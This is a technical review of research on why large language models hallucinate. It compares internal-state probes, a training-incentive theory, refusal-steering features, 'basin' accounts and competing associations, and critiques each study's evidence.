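In the Google DeepMind study *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model notices an error and whether it can fix it. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, always choosing its most probable next token, and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second attempt.

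Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a new one, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

Even the successful corrections don't show that Gemma had the right answer internally the first time. The second prompt contains the rejected answer and a request to check it, which may help Gemma retrieve a fact that it didn't retrieve from the question alone. Gemma may also have just given its next most likely answer.

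The study's highest probe scores are for predicting whether Gemma will approve its own answer, not whether the answer is correct. A probe on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicts this yes-or-no verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.958 among wrong answers alone. Since Gemma approves 68% of its errors, a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would miss those errors.

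A harder test is to predict from the hidden state which errors the model can fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence and output probabilities did not help predict which changes would succeed. The probe ranked a successful change above an unsuccessful one 61.4% of the time.

Other versions of the test gave higher scores. The AUROC was 0.774 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.81 to 0.86 when Gemma judged wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, and 0.862 on a task with only three possible labels.

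Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. The signal improves predictions that already include an estimate of how reliably the model can answer each question, so it reflects more than the question's difficulty. But it is weak in the case that matters most here, Gemma's own errors, where its score is 0.614.

Gemma uses the information at the line break. When the researchers replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, Gemma could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break, at layer 30 of 62, recovered about 74% of that ability. Probes could also predict the verdict from two later positions, but restoring the states there had no effect.

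All of this happens after the model has answered. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to the difference between recalling a fact and recognising whether an answer is right. By that analogy, a detected error could easily be a recall failure, in which the model couldn't retrieve "Oasis" from the question but could recognise that "Blur" was wrong.

### Angles between texts

Marín, who ran the forced-answer experiment, has also studied angles between vectors computed outside the language model. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) examines which errors a detector can find from the question and answer alone. It uses sentence encoders, which are separate networks that turn a whole text into one vector and are trained to place the vectors of related texts close together.

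For a question q and an answer r, he takes the direction from one vector to the other and compares it with a reference:

δ = (φ(r) − φ(q)) / ‖φ(r) − φ(q)‖ and Γ = δ · μ

Here φ is the encoder's vector, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average direction from question to answer in a set of verified correct pairs. Γ is the cosine of the angle between μ and the direction from the given question to its answer. If someone asks how CRISPR edits genes and the answer describes protein folding, the unfamiliar vocabulary should lower Γ. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" fits the question as well as "Canberra" does, so Marín predicts that Γ won't distinguish the two answers.

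Marín tested the prediction on 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. Γ had an AUROC of 0.535, which isn't significantly different from chance. A logistic regression on the encoder's vectors reached 0.731, but he attributes this to style, because the true answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones. He hasn't proved that every encoder of this kind must fail.

These results concern the text of an answer rather than the process that produced it. A sentence encoder gives "Sydney" the same vector whether the writer was a model that had stored "Canberra", a model that had never learned the fact, or a person. The hidden states of the model that wrote the answer may contain much more information. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, a classifier using vectors from BERT, an older text-encoding model, judged their statements with 54% accuracy, while one using the hidden states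 of OPT-6.7B reached 71%.

A detector with access only to the text can't observe whether a model turned away from a correct internal answer. The failure of text angles therefore doesn't refute Marín's measurements of angles inside LLaMA-2 and other models, or show that a detector based on hidden-state rotation must fail.

The forced-answer measurement couldn't serve as a detector in its current form because setting up its two runs requires knowing which answer is correct. A practical version would need a reference direction learned from other questions, as μ is in the text-based method, and might then pick up differences in topic or style, as other probes do.

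### What else a probe may have learned

A probe can score well by identifying which dataset a question comes from. If a researcher pools equal numbers of questions from two datasets, and the model gets 90% right on one and 30% on the other, a probe that identifies only the dataset would have an AUROC of 0.81. The TriLens paper avoids this by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers from every dataset. But balancing doesn't remove finer differences between questions. Cheang and colleagues' test sets were also balanced, yet page views still gave an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated errors.

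Another problem is how researchers obtain false answers. Marín checked how often a question's vector lies closer to the correct answer than to the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. The rate was 88% to 97%, depending on the encoder, on HaluEval, where ChatGPT generated the false answers. It was only 69% to 78% on 212 questions for which a non-expert had written wrong answers from memory.

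Marín attributes the gap to traces that a model leaves in text when someone asks it to write something false. His own control doesn't fit this explanation very well. When he asked a Claude model for false answers to the same 212 questions, the rate was 73% to 76%, about the same as for the human answers. HaluEval's correct and false answers also differ much more than the pairs in his own set, which he matched for length, and this may explain more of the gap than the instruction to write falsehoods does. Either way, a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a detector would find a model's ordinary errors.

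A probe that detects truth should work on any topic and any form of question, so testing it on new material is a useful check. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, report that Azaria and Mitchell's method and another well-known one fail to generalise in very basic ways. They also argue that such methods would probably fail even if language models had beliefs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also question the assumptions behind truth probes. They propose a probe with more than two classes, which at least allows for statements about which a model has no information either way.

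Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a score based on output probabilities, which requires no access to hidden states. Some probes did transfer between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the TriLens detector, which uses only entropies, had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.678 for Azaria and Mitchell's method. If hidden states contained a general marker of truth, one might expect a probe that uses the whole state to transfer at least as well. A classifier with thousands of inputs is more likely to pick up quirks of its training set, which could explain some of the difference. But the result also suggests that much of the signal that transfers between datasets is the model's uncertainty.

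## Explanations that need no turning away

If much of what probes detect is uncertainty, many hallucinations may be guesses. A model can guess without having a correct internal answer to turn away from. An explanation based on guessing must still show why the model lacks the right answer and why it answers anyway.

### Why unseen facts put a floor under the error rate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation on what training rewards and makes no claims about layers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper proves that a model that imitates well will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none. The argument extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't consider prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". The latest version is *Evaluating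 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Forty famous people account for 800 of them, with 20 each, and the other 200 are about 200 people who appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it is about one of those 200 people, so that the remaining 999 statements don't contain that birthday. Comparing a new statement from the same source with all 1,000 is almost the same as comparing the removed statement with the other 999, so about 20% of new statements will give birthdays that the training text lacks. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

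If people ask the model for birthdays in the same proportions, it will lack the fact about 20% of the time. When it names a date anyway, it will be right about once in 365 tries, so its overall error rate will be close to 20%. The model may have memorised all 200 rare birthdays, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their share matters because it indicates how many birthdays never appeared.

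The theorem is more careful. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term is tiny. The third matters more. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed floor is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. For the 1,000 statements in the example, the formula guarantees nothing.

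The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in the source text. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know a birthday makes no errors. But on 20% of questions it declines where the source would have given a date, which makes δ about 0.2 and cancels the floor on errors. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it rewards matching the source, but later training can raise δ again. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

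The floor comes from a more general result, which compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Take a test with equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid ones, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − V/E − δ

For one unseen birthday, there are 364 wrong dates (E) and one right date (V). A model with no information about the birthday gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so it rejects every date and gets the true half of the test wrong. The floor on its error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

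The theory works best for facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear. It would count against the theory if the error rate stayed the same however often a fact appeared in training. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up work that largely confirms the link between frequency and errors, but they also raise a case that is harder for the theory to explain. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although a real publication usually appears in many places. They suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Recall failures are also hard for the theory to explain, since the training text contained those facts and the model stored them.

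Kalai and colleagues treat letter counting as a weakness of the model, because it reads tokens rather than separate letters. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. But models that read tokens can still have information about letters, since Datta and colleagues' probes recovered letter counts from the hidden states of much smaller models.

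### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. One declines the remaining 300, while the other guesses and is right 10% of the time. The model that guesses gets 730 right and 270 wrong, so its accuracy is 73%, compared with 70% for the model that declines.

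If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − L(1 − q), which beats declining only when q is above L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and the guesser's score falls to 460, compared with 700 for the model that declines.

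Developers choose models and training methods partly by accuracy scores, so Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy tests help hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. They tested the incentive on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

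| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, although it removes about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third of those in Claude.

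Most of the errors that disappeared were answers the model didn't repeat, as one would expect from guesses. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. Some recall failures would also vary between attempts, however. The errors that remained are harder to explain as random guesses, though a model may tend to repeat the same guess.

The incentive explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it is unsure, so it applies equally to facts the model never stored and facts it can't recall. A direct test would be to train a model with penalties for errors. If the model still gave as many wrong answers, the incentive would be a poor explanation. Stating the penalty in the prompt made the four models decline more often. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, every model still scored below zero without the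 check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### A brake that fails to hold

A model that declines some questions must have some internal way to tell them from the rest. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

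Some directions respond almost only to known subjects and others almost only to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two directions distinguish the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine". The separation is clearest in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, before the model has produced any answer.

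The researchers then changed these signals in the chat version of the model while asking it 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time, and removing that direction from the weights made it decline much less often. The model normally declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers added the "known" direction.

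Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, features for known subjects suppress the model's default refusal. The researchers hypothesise that hallucinations often occur when this default switches off by mistake. For example, a band's name might activate these features, so the model starts answering even though it has no stored information about where the band first played.

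The idea that refusal is the default fits Gemma less well. If refusal were always on until a "known" signal turned it off, adding that signal should greatly reduce refusals. It reduced them only slightly, while removing the "unknown" signal had a large effect. In this model, refusal seems to depend more on the "unknown" signal turning it on than on the "known" signal turning it off.

The interventions were also very strong, at about twice the length of the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues compared them with ten random directions at the same strength, which helps rule out general disruption. But this comparison doesn't show that ordinary changes in the signal, which are presumably smaller, decide whether the model answers.

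Other results connect the signal to recall. Adding the "unknown" direction makes the later attention heads that normally retrieve facts about the subject attend to it less. Wrongly marking a known subject as unknown could therefore cause a recall failure as well as a refusal.

The chat models also have a more general signal of uncertainty at the end of the question. In the older Gemma 2B, the strongest such signal separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, even with refusals excluded. It responds to ordinary text about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. When the model answers despite a strong signal of this kind, it is overriding its uncertainty, but it may not have a correct answer to override.

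An informal experiment on Llama-2-13b-chat led to a similar idea, an internal "tug of war" between confidence and uncertainty. The model matched the user's style 97.5% of the time when the user sounded certain, but only 57.5% of the time when the user sounded unsure. Copying activations in the same layers could shift the style in either direction. This suggests a bias towards sounding confident, but the experiment measured only tone, not whether the model had the correct answers internally.

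The brake theory best explains confident answers when the subject seems familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. It would be weaker on errors where the alarm was already strong, or where restoring the alarm made no difference. Even a successful repair would only replace "Blur" with "I don't know", and getting the model to answer "Oasis" would take something else.

### Errors as basins

Several researchers describe recall with an analogy from physics, in which a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its basin. In one version, every learned fact has a basin. When the prompt contradicts a stored fact, two basins compete. When the model never learned the fact, it has no basin, and the hidden state drifts until the output layer picks a token anyway. Tests with made-up identifiers and codes support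 part of this account, since distance to the nearest learned basin separated recall from hallucination better than output entropy did.

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) propose nearly the reverse, that hallucination is itself a basin. Its centre is a default state, which they estimate by averaging the hidden states for uninformative inputs such as "The" and "Hello". If a question gives the model too little to work with, each layer moves the hidden state closer to the default until nothing specific to the question remains.

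If hallucinating states drift freely, they should be scattered, whereas a shared default should make them cluster. Cheang and colleagues' results favour the default for people the model knows little about, because the hidden states behind those errors resembled one another much more than the states behind correct answers did. The states behind errors that drew on strong associations did not cluster in this way.

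Cherukuri and Varshney's own evidence is weaker. They predict that true and false answers will separate clearly on short factual questions and overlap on common misconceptions. On HaluEval's factual questions, distance from the group centres has an AUROC of about 0.98 in three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. But the predicted pattern reverses in the two largest models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B scores only 0.57 on HaluEval and Mistral 7B only 0.70, while both score 0.94 on TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

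Some of the high scores look suspicious too. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts, Llama 3.2 1B scores a perfect 1.000 at its first layer. That is very early for a model to have recalled and combined facts, so the measure may be detecting differences in the text.

The mathematics has a problem of its own. One theorem gives the lower bound

(variance of factual states) / (variance of hallucinated states) ≥ C log(A + 1)

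where A is the number of valid answers and C depends on the model. The bound grows with A, so the ratio should be largest for summaries, which can be right in countless ways. The measured ratios run the other way, from 1.8 to 10 for factual questions and 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries.

They also moved factual states towards the centre of the hallucinated ones and found that the probability of hallucination rose. But they describe measuring that probability with a classifier trained on the same two groups of states. Moving a state from one group towards the other will usually change the classifier's output, regardless of what the model would have written.

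### A choice at the first token

Akarlar also describes basins, but in the movement from one generated token to the next. Akarlar sampled Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts and got at least two right answers and at least two wrong ones on 27 of them. Nearly half of those 27 contain a false premise, such as that the Amazon flows through Europe, and only four are plain factual questions.

For each of these prompts, the right and wrong runs have the same hidden states until the model samples its first token, which is partly a matter of chance. If "Oasis" has a probability of 40% and "Blur" 35%, the model will sometimes print "Blur" even though every layer did the same computation in both runs. This is the simplest case of an error without turning away. The sharp divergence after the first token is also limited as evidence, because by then the two runs have different inputs.

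Akarlar next copied hidden states between runs, with 24 trials at each setting. Copying a state from a wrong run into a correct one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying in the other direction corrected the answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that the hallucination basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The comparison lacks a suitable baseline for corruption. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without any patch, only 10.4% of answers were correct, which is a sensible baseline for corrections. A baseline for corruption would measure how often a correct run goes wrong after a harmless patch, and none of the control conditions does this. A high corruption rate may partly reflect the model's tendency to get these prompts wrong anyway.

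The correction rates are also unstable. The paper reports three different success rates for patching layer 20 at the first step: 33.3%, 29.2% and 12.5%, or eight, seven and three successes in 24 trials each. Akarlar bases the claim that escape takes a sustained intervention on the rise from 12.5% for one step to 33.3% for four, but the one-step rate varies just as much across the paper.

The theory would be doubtful if the first token rarely determined the answer, for instance if models often began with a wrong name and then corrected it. It also does little to explain errors that a model makes every time, even when it always picks its most probable token.

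### Associations that compete

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) looks for the source of wrong answers in strong associations, whereas in the basin accounts they can arise from almost nothing. It distinguishes an associative pathway, which links words that often occur together, from a contextual pathway, which computes what the prompt means. In this account, a hallucination occurs when the associative pathway overrides the contextual one. In one example, the prompt describes seeing a bass at a concert and asks whether it is a fish, and the model answers yes. In another, "Elon" and "tech" lead a model to Elon Musk when the question is about the less famous Elon Ganor.

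To track the contest through the layers, they combine several tools into a network of concepts and compute

strength = (total weight of correct pathways) / (total weight of all active pathways)

In a Qwen 3 example about a word with two meanings, a "money" meaning begins to compete with the correct "river" meaning at layer 15, and the wrong answer is settled by layer 28. Of the rival accounts, this comes closest to late suppression, because the correct meaning leads at first and then loses. But each meaning's strength is measured as a share, like Marín's κ, so the correct meaning's share could fall either because it was suppressed or because the wrong meaning grew stronger.

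Bhatia and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.863 between average strength and hallucination rate. Some correlation is hard to avoid, since someone has to label the correct pathways first and the strength comes from the final layer, right before the output. Predicting errors on new questions from the strength at an early layer would be more impressive.

The word-meaning examples also differ from the Boardwalk question in that the prompt contains the information needed to identify a bass as an instrument. The model fails to use that context. The Elon Ganor case is closer to an ordinary factual error, and it resembles the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues found for well-known people. A competing association can explain why a particular wrong answer is more likely, but it can't explain a random birthday that has no connection with the person.

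### Two memories of the same fact

Two claims that a model has learned about the same thing can also compete. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts on purpose. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people, and for half of them added a second biography that changed one detail, such as the person's university. They trained four models, with 1 to 4 billion weights each, on all the biographies. For comparison, they trained a clean copy of each model without the contradictory versions.

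In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the logit lens shows uncertainty falling at the same pace in both copies until layer 40. After that, uncertainty keeps falling in the clean copy but rises in the conflicted one. The other three models show the same pattern. Pham and colleagues conclude that a model forms its prediction early and that the conflicting memory affects it only in the last layers.

The measure here is entropy, which doesn't identify the most likely token. The model also has no way to tell which university is correct, because both claims came from its training text and nothing marks one of them as true. The result is easy to mistake for late suppression because a second answer appears late and takes probability from one that had been likely.

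More informative evidence comes from interventions in which the researchers took cases where the model gave the second claim and tried to bring back the first. Turning off the 30 attention heads that most supported the second claim worked in 43% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Amplifying the heads that supported the first claim fivefold worked in 84% to 99%. So the first claim was often still available, and turning off the heads that supported the second could be enough to make the model give the first.

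Results were weaker for facts from DynamicQA, a collection of real facts, including disputed and changing ones. Turning off the heads worked in 33% to 52% of cases, and amplification worked in 48% to 78%. Even these conflicts were partly artificial, because the researchers added false versions of the facts during training. A few heads recur across many conflicts, but patching them had only a modest effect. Pham and colleagues therefore doubt that models have one general circuit for settling conflicts. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the conflicting claims, and that the prompt determines which is stronger.

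The account covers errors about facts on which the training text disagrees, including outdated facts and popular myths. It would fail for errors where the model shows no trace of a second claim, however the prompt is worded. The experiments also leave out the MLPs, where Jiang and colleagues found the late reduction of correct answers. A useful next step would be to train a model on a true claim many times and a false one only occasionally, then examine the prompts on which the model gives the false claim.

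### What each account predicts

These theories can all be true of different errors, and some can apply to the same error. For example, a model might not have learned someone's birthday because it never appeared in training, answer anyway because the name looked familiar, and then pick a date by chance. The table lists what each theory predicts for the errors it covers. An asterisk marks a prediction that follows from the theory but doesn't appear in the work behind it. Most entries on thinking time have an asterisk because, apart from the letter-counting example, that work offers little evidence about it.

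| Explanation | Correct token through the layers | Answer after rewording | Patching or steering | Thinking before answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact missing from training | Never stands out from other plausible answers* | Usually wrong, often in different ways* | No state from the model's other runs supplies the fact, unless the prompt contained it* | Little help, unless the model can infer the fact* |
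| Failed brake | Need not rise at all* | Still wrong while the subject seems familiar* | A stronger "unknown" signal produces a refusal | May lead the model to notice the gap and decline* |
| Collapse to a default state | Fades or never rises as the state nears the default* | Better if the new wording gives the model more to work with* | Steering away from hallucinated states reduces errors | Helps if the added text is informative* |
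| Chance at the first token | May be a close rival until the model picks a token* | Can change even when the wording doesn't | A state from a correct run sometimes corrects a wrong one | Helps if it comes before the model commits to an answer* |
| Competing associations or memories | May lead until a rival overtakes it, without its own score falling* | Depends on which claim the wording favours | Weakening the rival or strengthening the correct claim restores the answer | Can strengthen either side* |
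| Late suppression | Leads, then later layers lower its score | Correct if the new wording avoids the suppression* | Disabling the suppressing layers restores the answer | Helps only if it changes what the late layers do* |
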